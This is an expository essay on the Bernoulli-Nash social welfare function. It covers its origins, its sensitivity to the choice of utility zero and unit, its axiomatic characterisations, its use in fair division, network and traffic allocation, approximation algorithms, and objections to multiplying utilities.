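Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that an extra sum of money adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. He therefore valued a gamble by the geometric mean of the amounts it might leave the gambler with. An even chance of ending up with 100 or 400 ducats is then worth the same as having 200 ducats for certain, although the average is 250. The social welfare function combines the utilities of different people in the way Bernoulli combined the possible results of one person's gamble. It also bears Nash's name because his bargaining solution uses the product of the bargainers' gains.

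*Social Welfare Orderings*, a chapter of Boadway and Bruce's 1984 textbook, uses "Bernoulli-Nash" for both the weighted and the unweighted product of utilities. The chapter describes the function as utilitarian in the logarithms of utility but gives no history of the name. Moulin calls it the Nash collective utility function.

Bernoulli applied the logarithm to money, whereas the Bernoulli-Nash function applies it to utility. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their income, the utilitarian sum ranks distributions by the product of incomes. The Bernoulli-Nash function multiplies these utilities, which favours equality more strongly. With logarithms to base 10, incomes of 10 and 1,000 give utilities of 1 and 3, while two incomes of 90 give about 1.95 each. The sum is higher for the unequal incomes (4 against 3.91), but the product is higher for the equal ones (3.82 against 3).

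### From choosing an agreement to ranking every state

For Ann and Ben, the Nash solution selects (5, 2) and does not rank the other points. If the zero is the disagreement point, which is what each gets with no deal, the Bernoulli-Nash function assigns 10 to (5, 2) and 7.5 to (2.5, 3). It also assigns 9 to (3, 3), which they cannot reach. With this zero, the feasible point with the highest value is always the Nash solution.

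But suppose we set the zero of Ann's utility at a very low level of welfare, 5 units below what she has with no deal. An agreement worth (a, b) then has the value (a + 5) × b, and the best point on their line is (2.5, 3). Ann starts with 5 units on this scale, so any gain is a smaller percentage of what she has, and the best point gives more to Ben.

The social welfare function also handles ties more easily, because it ranks agreements with the same product equally. A bargaining solution that must return a single agreement needs another way to choose between them.

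d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, define the Nash ranking relative to a fixed status quo and only for states that everyone strictly prefers to it. They remark that this leaves the other states unranked. Bargainers lose little by this, because nobody has to accept an agreement that makes them worse off. A government may have to decide which of two towns to flood, however, and if each choice leaves someone below the zero point, the function offers no guidance. Multiplying anyway would be absurd, since two losses have a positive product.

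### Three states compared

Suppose three people face a choice between three states.

| State | Utilities | Sum | Product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 8, 1) | 19 | 80 | 1 |
| B | (7, 6, 3) | 16 | 126 | 3 |
| C | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 64 | 4 |

A is best by the sum, B by the product and C by maximin. Moving from A to B lowers the first person's utility by 30% and the second's by 25%, but triples the third's. Since 0.7 × 0.75 × 3 is about 1.58, the product rises. Moving from B to C raises the third person's utility by only a third but lowers the first person's by 43% and the second's by 33%, so the product falls.

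These choices depend in different ways on the numbers that represent people's utilities:

| Change to the utilities | Sum picks | Product picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Third person's × 10 | C | B | A |
| Everyone's + 10 | A | A | C |
| Third person's + 10 | A | A | A |

Multiplying the third person's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so B is still best. The sum now depends mainly on the third person, so it is highest in C, where that person does best. Maximin now selects A because the third person is no longer worse off than both of the others in any state. If the unit was arbitrary, the choices under the sum and maximin have changed for no good reason. But if we multiplied by 10 because we discovered that the third person has ten times as much at stake as we thought, the ranking by products doesn't reflect that discovery.

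Adding 10 to all the utilities leaves the differences between states and the preferences between gambles unchanged, but it alters the percentage changes. Moving from B to A cuts the third person's utility by two thirds on the original scale, but by only 15% on the new one, from 13 to 11. The other two people's utilities rise by 18% and 12.5% on the new scale, so A now has the larger product.

The best state switches from B to A once we add more than 2. If we subtract 2.95, the third person's utility in A falls below zero, and C has a larger product than B. Each of the three states is therefore best for some choice of zero. When the zero is far below everyone's utility, equal absolute changes are nearly equal percentage changes, so the product ranks states almost as the sum does. When the zero is just below the worst-off person's utility, even small changes in that person's utility are large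 percentage changes, so the product behaves more like maximin.

The choice of zero and unit also affects what people gain by misreporting their utilities. Moulin points out that people gain by exaggerating the scale of their utilities under the sum and by understating it under maximin, while neither changes which state maximizes the product. However, under both the product and maximin, people gain by claiming a higher zero, which makes them look worse off in every state. The last row of the table shows the reverse, where adding 10 to the third person's utilities changes the state that maximizes the product from B to A, the worst state for that person.

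Sometimes more than one zero point for utility seems natural. Moulin discusses where to put a public facility when people want to live close to it. Suppose one resident lives at the west end of a street one kilometre long, and another lives in the middle. If utility is zero when the facility is a kilometre away, the product of their utilities is largest with the facility 250 metres from the west end. If each person's utility is instead zero when the facility is at the worst location on the street for them, the product is largest with the facility in the middle. The resident in the middle can never be more than 500 metres from the facility, so if it is 250 metres away, they lose half of their utility when the zero is their own worst location, but only a quarter when the zero is a distance of one kilometre.

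### Between the sum and maximin

The sum, the product and maximin all belong to one family of rules, which rank states by a power mean of the utilities:

((u₁^p + u₂^p + ... + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks states as the sum does. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but when p is close to 0, u^p is approximately 1 + p ln u. The power mean then ranks states in nearly the same way as the sum of the logarithms, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest utility.

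| Exponent p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 6.33 | 5.33 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 5.43 | 5.18 | 4 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4.31 | 5.01 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.45 | 4.67 | 4 |
| −5 | 1.25 | 3.70 | 4 |
| Minus infinity (lowest utility) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The exponent p determines how much a small gain counts at different levels of utility. A small gain for someone with utility 1 counts as much as a gain 10^(1 − p) times as large for someone with utility 10. This factor is 1 under the sum, 10 under the product, and 100 when p is −1. *Social Welfare Orderings* therefore uses 1 − p as a parameter for how much society cares about equality.

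Exponents above 1 favour inequality. With p = 2, for example, (10, 0) ranks above (5, 5), because 10² + 0² = 100 and 5² + 5² = 50. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle excludes such rules by requiring that social welfare not fall when a better-off person gives utility to a worse-off one, if the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks.

B is the best of the three states for every exponent between about −3.3 and 0.36, so preferring a compromise like B is not by itself a reason to choose the product. The product is the only member of the family whose ranking stays the same when one changes each person's unit separately.

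### Why separate units require the logarithm

The usual derivation begins with separability, which Moulin calls independence of unconcerned agents. If someone has the same utility in two states, the level of that utility must not affect how the two states compare.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not separable. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a family of rules that give more weight to people with lower utility ranks. Suppose the weights for three people are 3, 2 and 1, from the lowest utility to the highest. Two of the people can have utilities of either (2, 10) or (5, 5). If the third person has 1 in both cases, the equal division is better, by 18 to 17. If the third person has 20, the unequal division is better, by 46 to 45. Someone who cares about the overall pattern of inequality might accept this result and reject separability.

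Moulin defends the condition partly on practical grounds. Without it, we would need an exact list of everyone whose utility could influence a decision, including people the decision doesn't affect. For example, a city choosing the site of a clinic might have to find out how well off people are in the next town.

If there are at least three people and the ranking has no sudden jumps, separability implies that we can rank states by adding up transformed utilities. When the rule treats people alike, the transformation g is the same for everyone, and the sum is g(u₁) + g(u₂) + ... + g(uₙ). One can then find g as follows, assuming it is smooth and writing g′ for its slope:

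1. Suppose a small change raises Ann's utility u by x%, lowers Ben's utility v by y%, and leaves social welfare the same. Ann's term in the sum rises in proportion to x × u × g′(u), and Ben's falls in proportion to y × v × g′(v), so these two amounts are equal.
2. Multiply all of Ann's utilities by some positive number k. The percentages x and y stay the same. If Ann's unit doesn't matter, the change must still leave social welfare the same, so x × ku × g′(ku) must also equal y × v × g′(v).
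3. It follows that ku × g′(ku) = u × g′(u) for every k, so u × g′(u) is a constant, c.
4. The slope of g is therefore c/u. The functions with this slope are c ln u plus a constant, so ranking by the sum of g is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms.

If we require only that changing everyone's unit by the same factor makes no difference, u × g′(u) can also be proportional to a power of u. This gives the whole family of power means.

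The result does not require separability if the rule is anonymous, meaning that it ignores who has which utility. Take state A, with utilities (10, 8, 1). By anonymity, (10, 1, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 10). Multiplying the second person's utilities by 8 must preserve this, so (10, 8, 1) is as good as (1, 8, 10). Again by anonymity, (1, 8, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 8). Multiplying the third person's utilities by 10 makes (1, 8, 10) as good as (1, 1, 80), so A is as good as (1, 1, 80).

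The same steps show that A is as good as any other state with positive utilities whose product is 80, including the one in which all three people have 4.31. They also show that B is as good as a state in which everyone has 5.01. Everyone prefers that state to the one with 4.31, so B must rank above A.

Moulin gives similar results for the rival rules. The sum is the only rule in his framework whose ranking stays the same when we add a different constant to each person's utilities. Leximin, the refinement of maximin, is the only rule that satisfies the transfer principle and whose ranking stays the same when we apply the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities.

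### What the zero adds to preferences

A rule can combine people's preferences fairly without comparing their units of utility, although the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is impossible in a more general setting. Suppose a social ranking depends only on people's utilities, always puts one option above another when everyone prefers it, and stays the same when we replace each person's utilities with any other numbers in the same order. Then one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always decide the ranking. Sen later showed that the result still holds when utilities also represent preferences between gambles, so that we may change only each person's unit and zero.

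The product avoids this result because its zeros are fixed. *Social Welfare Orderings* explains that when only the unit of utility is arbitrary, percentage changes can be compared between people. For example, "Ann's utility rises by 20% and Ben's falls by 10%" remains true in any units. The chapter shows that the only rankings left are then weighted products and dictatorships, and that anonymity makes the weights equal.

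The Bernoulli-Nash function therefore compares gains and losses across people. Doubling one person's utility exactly offsets halving another's, at every level of welfare. Whether this is fair depends on where each person's zero of utility is set, which preferences between ordinary outcomes do not determine.

Boadway and Bruce also raise a difficulty for arguments of this kind. Restrictions on how utilities compare could reflect a lack of evidence or the ethical judgements of the planner who ranks the states. If they reflect ethical judgements, Boadway and Bruce ask why the planner should accept restrictions that rule out most rankings instead of directly choosing the ranking that expresses those judgements.

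The derivation is most persuasive when we have good reason to fix each person's zero but no way to compare their units. Sometimes we can also compare units. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the numbers in a social ranking could represent something other than utility, such as life expectancy. Years of life have a natural zero and a common unit, so we don't need a rule that ignores the unit. One could still prefer the product because it gives more weight to people with short lives, but other power means do too.

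### Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura set each person's zero of utility at a special state, the origin, which is at least as bad for everyone as any other state under consideration. An example might be a disaster that kills everybody. Society ranks lotteries over states, and each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility. The welfare of a lottery is the product of people's expected utility gains over the origin.

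We can use gambles that involve the origin to find the percentages needed for the product. Suppose the utilities in A, B and C are gains over the origin. The first person is then indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A with the origin otherwise, because 7 is 70% of 10. For the second person, the chance of A would have to be 75%. The third person prefers B, and is indifferent between A for certain and a 1/3 chance of B with the origin otherwise. Going from A to B thus multiplies the three utilities by 0.7, 0.75 and 3, which multiplies their product by 1.575, so we can rank B above A without knowing how anyone's unit compares with anyone else's. As with gains over a disagreement point, adding 10 to everyone's utilities no longer makes a difference.

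The theorem relies on four conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers one lottery to another, society does too.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's preferences doesn't change the social ranking.
- Continuity: small changes in the lotteries don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: how society ranks two lotteries depends only on how people compare them with each other and with the origin, whatever the lotteries contain.

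The last condition excludes all information about two lotteries except the kind that the gambles above reveal. It differs from Nash's independence axiom, which concerns shrinking a set of possible agreements.

In outline, the proof sets everyone's utility at the origin to 0, which leaves only the units arbitrary. By independence with neutrality, the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the ratio between each person's utilities from the two, so changing anyone's unit doesn't affect the ranking. The argument that showed A to be as good as (1, 1, 80) then applies, so any two lotteries with the same positive product of utilities are equally good. By the Pareto condition, lotteries with larger products are better, and continuity extends the result to lotteries that leave someone no better off than at the origin.

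Most of the ethical content is in the choice of the origin and in the last condition. If the origin is terrible, most policies change people's gains over it by only a few percent, and the product ranks policies approximately by the sum of these percentages. The strong priority for the worst-off that we saw in the example with A, B and C then largely disappears, unless some people are close to the origin. A person who regards the origin as only mildly bad has a small gain over it, so the same improvement in their life is a larger percentage of their gain, and counts for more, than it would for someone who dreads the origin.

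The theorem also requires expected utility, which people who make Allais's choices violate. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* extends the approach to such people by directly comparing the probabilities at which they become indifferent, still with a common worst state as the origin. For people who follow expected utility, these probabilities multiply. If B is worth a 70% chance of A, and C is worth a 50% chance of B, then C is worth a 35% chance of A. Other people's probabilities may not multiply this way, so the resulting social ranking is complete and transitive only under certain conditions, which the paper identifies.

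### A separate zero for each person

People may not agree on which state is worst. *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) measures each person's utility from that person's own worst relevant outcome, so no common origin is needed. In Nash's bargaining problem, by contrast, the disagreement point is a single event that affects all parties.

Sprumont's central condition, independence of harmless expansions, requires that the ranking of existing options stay the same when we add an outcome that nobody considers worse than their previous worst outcome. The condition is useful when it is hard to know how good outcomes could get.

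His motivating example concerns research on two diseases. Each disease could have no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, worth 0, 1/2 or 1 to the patient with that disease. Suppose one policy is certain to produce a good treatment for the first disease and has a 40% chance of producing one for the second. Another policy has a 40% chance of producing a good treatment for the first disease and an 80% chance for the second. The patients' expected utilities are (0.5, 0.2) under the first policy and (0.2, 0.4) under the second.

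Relative utilitarianism adds up utilities after setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. It ranks the first policy higher, by 0.7 to 0.6. Suppose scientists then learn that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible. The second patient's best outcome is now a good treatment, so that patient's utilities double, and relative utilitarianism ranks the second policy higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. The ranking reverses even though neither policy could have produced an excellent treatment. The product of the utilities ranks the first policy higher in both cases, by 0.10 to 0.08 and then by 0.20 to 0.16.

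Sprumont proved that this condition, continuity and a Pareto condition together imply that social welfare must be a weighted product of people's utilities, each measured from that person's worst outcome. Under the Pareto condition, society prefers whatever everyone prefers and is indifferent whenever everyone is. If people also agree on the probabilities, anonymity makes the weights equal.

But adding an outcome that somebody considers worse than all the existing ones can reverse the ranking. For Ann and Ben, the worst relevant outcome gives each of them 0, and the product is largest for a coin toss between their plans. Now suppose the relevant outcomes include an accident that would leave Ann at −90 and Ben at 0. Measured from the accident, Ann has 100 under her own plan and 90 under Ben's. If her plan is chosen with probability p, the product is (90 + 10p) × 4(1 − p), which is largest at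 p = 0. The best choice is then Ben's plan with certainty, even though neither plan could lead to the accident. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes are relevant, and this decision can matter as much as the choice of a disagreement point in bargaining.

Sprumont also considers problems where the best outcome is easier to identify than the worst, such as sharing a burden. The mirror-image condition then leads to an unattractive rule, which minimizes the product of people's shortfalls from their best outcomes. When two people want opposite things, this rule ranks giving one of them everything above tossing a coin, because a shortfall of 0 for one person makes the product 0.

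### When people disagree about probabilities

Sprumont's theorem applies to people who have different beliefs about what will happen. It builds on a theory by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person's choices reveal both their utilities and their probabilities. Social welfare is the product of people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities.

Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a festival. An outdoor festival is worth 10 to each of them if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor one is worth 5 to each either way. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of a dry day, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. The outdoor festival therefore has an expected utility of 9 for Ann and 4 for Ben, and the product is 36. The indoor festival's product is 25. With equal weights, they should hold the festival outdoors, although Ben would prefer it indoors.

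The weights can depend on people's beliefs but not on their utilities. If Ann's weight is below about 0.28 and Ben has the rest, the indoor festival is better. Sprumont's conditions do not determine the weights, even if we also require equal treatment of people and of possible events. One permitted scheme weights people in proportion to how many others share their beliefs, and other schemes favour people with unusual beliefs.

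Using everyone's own probabilities is controversial. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin objected that people can agree on a policy for incompatible reasons. One resident may support a bridge because she wants more traffic and expects the bridge to increase it, while another supports it because he wants less traffic and expects the bridge to reduce it. At least one of them has misjudged the likely effects, and Mongin doubted that such agreement should bind society. Sprumont accepts that the Pareto condition is problematic when people really disagree about how likely events are, but he keeps it because the probabilities in Savage's theory may also reflect other personal considerations.

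The social ranking itself generally violates Savage's conditions for rational choice, even when people agree on the probabilities. If two people want opposite outcomes, the product ranks a coin toss between the outcomes above getting either one for certain. Someone who maximizes expected utility never prefers a lottery to all of its possible prizes. Sprumont defends the toss as fairer because it gives both people a chance, but the violation also opens the function to an objection based on Harsanyi's theorem about social preferences.

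## What the product guarantees when goods are divided

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a car, a bike and a book. Each person's value for a set of items is the sum of that person's values for the items in it.

| | Car | Bike | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Receiving nothing is the natural zero point. The utilitarian sum is largest when Ann gets everything, since she has the higher number for every item. The product is largest when Ben gets the car and Ann gets the bike and the book, which gives 9 × 3 = 27. No other allocation has a product above 20.

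Ann values her bike and book together at 9 and Ben's car at 6. Ben values the car at 3, and the bike and book together also at 3. Neither would rather have the other's items, so neither envies the other. None of the axioms behind the product is about envy, so its absence needs another explanation, which is easiest to see when people can share the items.

### A market with equal budgets

If Ann and Ben can share an item, for example by using the bike on different days, the product is largest when Ben has the car and 15% of the bike and Ann has everything else. Their utilities are then 8.25 and 3.3.

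They could reach the same division by shopping. Give each of them 33 tokens that are worthless outside this market, and set the following prices:

| Item | Price | Ann's value per token | Ben's value per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bike | 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Book | 16 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Ann gets the most value per token from the bike and the book, and Ben from the car and the bike. Ann pays 16 for the book and 17 for 85% of the bike. Ben pays 30 for the car and 3 for the rest of the bike. Both spend their whole budget, and everything is sold.

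Such prices exist for any number of people and items. Let everyone's budget be 1, and let u be a person's utility when the product is largest.

1. Moving a small share of an item from its owner to someone else cannot raise the product. The item's value divided by u is therefore at least as high for its owner as for anyone else. Make this ratio the price of the item.
2. Each person then gets exactly u in value per unit of money from the items they own, and at most u from any other item.
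3. A person's bundle is worth u to them in total, so it costs exactly 1.
4. Everyone else's bundle also costs 1, so it is worth at most u to that person. Nobody envies anyone.

With n people, all the goods together cost n, so they are worth at most n × u to someone whose own share is worth u. Everyone therefore also gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own estimate.

An exercise sheet from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists the conditions behind these steps for buyers with any budgets. Unequal budgets correspond to a weighted product, and step 4 then fails, because a richer person's bundle costs more. According to lecture slides from MIT, the market result also holds when values are not additive, as long as they are concave and doubling a bundle doubles its value.

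Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale introduced this optimization problem in 1959. They wanted to combine the beliefs of people who bet on horses, as *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) describes. The economist Hal Varian later proposed the market with equal budgets as a method of fair division.

Maximizing the product is fair in that it treats people as if they had equal purchasing power in the market, whatever the size of the numbers they report. This is attractive when they have equal claims to the goods, as heirs often do, but less so if Ben needs the car to get to hospital, because he still gets only 33 tokens.

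### Shared networks and roads

In the late 1990s the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a criterion, proportional fairness, for sharing the capacity of communication networks. It selects the same allocation as maximizing the product. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) defines an allocation as proportionally fair if, in a switch to any other allocation, the winners' percentage gains add up to no more than the losers' percentage losses.

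Suppose two links in a row can each carry 1 unit of traffic. One user sends data over both links, and two others use one link each.

| Rule | Long route | Each short route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Moving from the product's allocation to maximin's raises the long route's rate by 50% and lowers each short route's by 25%, so the percentage changes add up to zero. No alternative can have a positive total, because a small step towards it would then raise the product, which is already at its maximum.

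Prices work here too. If each link has a price of 1.5 per unit and everyone has a budget of 1, the user of the long route pays twice as much per unit and gets half the rate. *Eisenberg–Gale markets* (2010) places Kelly's networks and the market for goods in one class.

Choosing a rule for a road is harder because only the drivers know how urgent their trips are. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) considers a highway with a few fast lanes. If a controller asks drivers how urgent their trips are, everyone has a reason to claim the maximum. This problem is general. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, with three or more possible outcomes and no payments, a rule that never rewards lying and never passes up an outcome that would be better for someone and worse for no one must pick a person at random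 and give them their favourite outcome.

Tolls avoid this difficulty but favour the rich. Elokda and colleagues instead propose "karma", tokens that drivers cannot trade for money. Drivers bid karma for the fast lanes each day, and the winners spend karma, which the system redistributes among all drivers. Someone who bids high every day soon runs out, so drivers benefit from saving karma for urgent trips.

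They recommend judging such a system by the product of people's average benefits over a long period. Suppose one place is free each day, and Ann and Ben are each in a hurry on a random half of the days. The place is worth 5 to Ann when she is in a hurry and 1 when she is not, and 50 and 10 to Ben. Maximizing the sum of benefits would give Ben the place every day. The product for a single day can't guide the choice, because it is 0 whoever gets the place. The product of the long-run averages is largest if the place goes to whoever is in a hurry, with a coin toss when both or neither are. Ann then averages 2 and Ben 20, a third more for each than with a coin toss every day.

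Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a karma economy maximizes this long-run product. Their result is for a model, and it would apply to real drivers only if they bid roughly as the equilibrium predicts. The argument for the product is weaker where people's needs can be measured in a common unit, such as litres of drinking water.

### Items that nobody can share

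When two people want a single item that they cannot share, one will envy the other. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good. Ann may envy Ben, but only if removing some item from his bundle would end her envy. In a theorem first presented at a conference in 2016, they showed that if values are additive, every allocation with the largest product is Pareto optimal and meets this standard.

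An allocation that maximizes the product of utilities is Pareto optimal, because any allocation that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a larger product. For envy, suppose everyone has positive utility but Ann would still envy Ben no matter which single item was taken from him.

1. Among the items of Ben's that Ann values, choose the one with the lowest ratio of his value to hers. This item's share of the bundle's total value is no larger for Ben than for Ann.
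2. Ann prefers the rest of Ben's bundle to her own. His whole bundle is therefore worth more to her than her own items and the chosen item together.
3. Give Ann the chosen item. Ben loses a fraction s of his utility, and the item provides a fraction t of Ann's new utility. By steps 1 and 2, s is smaller than t.
4. The product changes by a factor of (1 − s)/(1 − t), which is more than 1. The original allocation therefore did not have the largest product.

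Maximin can produce this kind of envy. In the inheritance example, it allows Ann to have only the book, for a utility of 4, while Ben has the car and the bike, for a utility of 5. Even without the car, Ben would have the bike, which Ann prefers to her book. Moving the bike to Ann reduces Ben's utility by 40%, but the bike accounts for 56% of Ann's new utility, so the product rises from 20 to 27.

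Taking turns picking items also limits envy to one item, but two people may still be able to trade one item for several and both benefit. If no allocation gives everyone something, Caragiannis and colleagues first give something to as many people as possible and then maximize the product among them.

The non-profit website Spliddit, where users divide 1,000 points among the goods, adopted the product rule in May 2016. A user had tested the previous method on an example with three people and five equally valuable items, and it gave one person three items and the others one each. The product rule gives two people two items each and the third person one, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1.

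Another standard is the maximin share, which is what a person could secure by sorting the items into one bundle per person and taking the last one left. Maximizing the product guarantees each person only 62% of this share with two people and 50% with three. In 1,281 real cases from Spliddit, however, everyone got their full share more than 95% of the time, and nobody got less than three quarters of it.

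The theorem assumes additive values, but a bike may be worth less to someone who already has a car. With such diminishing returns, maximizing the product guarantees only a weaker condition, which measures envy by how much the other person's items would add to the value of one's own. For some broader classes of values, no rule can always achieve both Pareto optimality and envy-freeness up to one good.

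The guarantee also depends on the values people report, and they can sometimes gain by lying. If Ben claims that the car is worth 55 to him, the book 45 and the bike nothing, the product rule gives him the car and the book. Their true value to him is 4, whereas he would get 3 by reporting honestly. In *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show that when people either want an item or don't, a suitable tie-breaking rule prevents even groups from gaining by lying.

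### Why other welfare functions allow more envy

Suppose Ann and Ben divide 200 identical coins, each worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The power means described earlier give very different divisions:

| Rule | Ann's coins | Ben's coins |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 200 | 0 |
| Power mean with p = 1/2 | 182 | 18 |
| Product | 100 | 100 |
| Power mean with p = −1 | 48 | 152 |
| Maximin | 19 | 181 |

With 2,000 coins the gaps are about ten times as large, so under every rule here except the product, the number of coins one must remove to end the envy grows without limit as coins are added. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that among rules that maximize a continuous, strictly increasing function of people's utilities, the product is the only one that guarantees envy-freeness up to k goods, whatever fixed k is chosen.

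Their proof also uses identical items. When there are very many, limiting envy to k items forces a nearly equal split, so the rule must rank the utilities from an equal split at least as high as the lists from other splits. Because people's values per item can be anything, an equal split can produce any list of positive utilities. Moving 1% of one person's items to another, starting from an equal split, lowers the first person's utility by 1% and raises the second's by 1%. Small changes of equal percentages therefore cannot improve on any list. Since a series of them can lead from any list to any other with the same product, the rule must rank all lists with the same product equally.

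This argument for the product does not assume scale invariance. Each person judges envy by comparing bundles using their own values, so the unit doesn't matter. For the same reason, the theorem will not persuade someone who thinks Ann should get more coins because she needs them more. The result also requires the rule to work for all possible values. Celine and colleagues note that when all utilities are whole numbers, envy is also limited to one good by a rule that maximizes the sum of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u across people, where u is each person's utility.

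### Finding the best allocation

Computers can efficiently find the division that maximizes the product of utilities when each good can be split. When goods are indivisible, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even for two people who agree on what each good is worth, because maximizing the product then means splitting the total value as evenly as possible, which is itself NP-hard.

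Researchers therefore look for fast algorithms that guarantee some fraction of the highest possible geometric mean. Allowing people to share items gives a poor starting point. If two people share a diamond worth 100 and a pebble worth 1 equally, each gets 50.5, but the highest geometric mean without sharing is only 10. Newer algorithms instead start by giving each person a lottery over whole bundles, and average the logarithms of the bundles' values. An even chance of the diamond or the pebble then counts as 10, the correct figure. The algorithms then turn these lotteries into an actual allocation, with some loss.

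Lee (2015), in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items*, reports that the first algorithm with a fixed guarantee, by Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis, achieved at least about 35% of the optimum, a factor of 2.889. By 2018 the guarantee for additive values had reached 69.2%, a factor of e^(1/e). Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations*, made the first improvement since then, but Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, cite an estimate that it is only about 10^(−80).

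Lee also proved that getting arbitrarily close to the optimum is NP-hard. Guaranteeing more than 93.5% of the optimum is now known to be NP-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowers this limit to 92.9% if the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim about the difficulty of a labelling problem, is true. Nobody knows where the true limit lies between 69% and 93%.

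Unequal weights can make the problem harder. In *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for cases where a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The algorithm stays within a constant factor of the optimum when the weights are equal, but the factor can grow with the square root of the number of people when one person has almost all the weight.

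*Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* points out that an approximate optimum can also lose the fairness that made the product attractive. The allocation that leaves Ann with only the book reaches 86% of the best geometric mean, above the guaranteed 69%, yet she would still be envious if any one item were removed from the bundle she envies. Exact solutions are often practical for problems of moderate size, despite the worst-case difficulty. Caragiannis and colleagues' algorithm for Spliddit handled 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds.

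## Objections to multiplying utilities

Suppose one person has a utility of 0.001 and ten others have 100 each. Raising the first person's utility to 1 multiplies the product by 1,000, while halving the utilities of nine others divides it by 512. Under the Bernoulli-Nash function, raising the first person to 1 is therefore an improvement even if nine of the others fall from 100 to 50. If all ten fell to 50, the product would be divided by 1,024 and the overall change would be a loss.

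Ng (1981) objected in *Bentham or Nash?* that a change in welfare that someone hardly notices could outweigh enormous changes for other people. A rise in one person's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 is tiny, but it doubles that person's utility, so it offsets someone else's fall from 1,000 to 500.

This happens because the logarithm has no lower limit. It falls by about 2.3 each time utility is divided by ten, however low utility already is. The power mean with exponent 1/2, which adds up square roots, also favours the worst-off, but a square root cannot fall below 0. Raising one person from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, which is less than the 2.9 lost when another person falls from 100 to 50. So a welfare function can give priority to the badly off without giving them as much as the product does.

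Multiplying utilities can also favor harming the badly off. Doubling the utilities of ten people who have 100 each multiplies the product by 1,024, which is enough to justify reducing another person's utility from 1 to 0.001. Large enough gains to others can justify reducing that person's utility to any level above zero, but not to zero itself.

### Zero and negative utilities

As in Moulin's example of music in an office, the function ranks all states in which someone has 0 equally. For example, (0, 1, 1) ties with (0, 100, 100), although two people are far better off in the second state and nobody is worse off. The function also ranks any state in which everyone is even slightly above 0 over any state in which someone has 0, so it ranks (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) above (0, 100, 100).

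The product is not a meaningful measure of welfare when some utilities are negative, because it can rise when someone is harmed. The product of (−2, −3) is 6, and it rises to 12 if the first person's utility falls to −4. The product of (−1, 10) is −10, and it rises to −1 if the second person's utility falls to 1. The logarithmic version doesn't help, since zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

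One reply is to choose a lower zero. If the zero is 10 units lower, the person who started at 0.001 goes from 10.001 to 11, a gain of 10%. Someone who falls from 100 to 50 on the old scale now goes from 110 to 60, a loss of 45%, so the gain no longer justifies even one such loss. But as the zero moves down, the ranking approaches that of the utilitarian sum, and it loses its priority for the worst-off along with the extreme consequences of that priority. This reply also requires a limit on how bad a life can be, since we would have to move the zero again if we discovered a worse possibility.

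Another reply is to set a floor. We could count everyone below 1 as having exactly 1, but then raising someone from 0.001 to 0.9 would not count as an improvement, even though the people below the floor need improvements most. Or we could exclude every state that leaves someone below the floor and rank the rest by the product. This resembles the Nash solution, which is chosen only from agreements where nobody loses. It works if at least one available state leaves nobody below the floor. If none does, we could first minimize the number of people below it, but then lifting one person just over the floor would take precedence over any benefit to everyone else, and Ng's objection would apply again.

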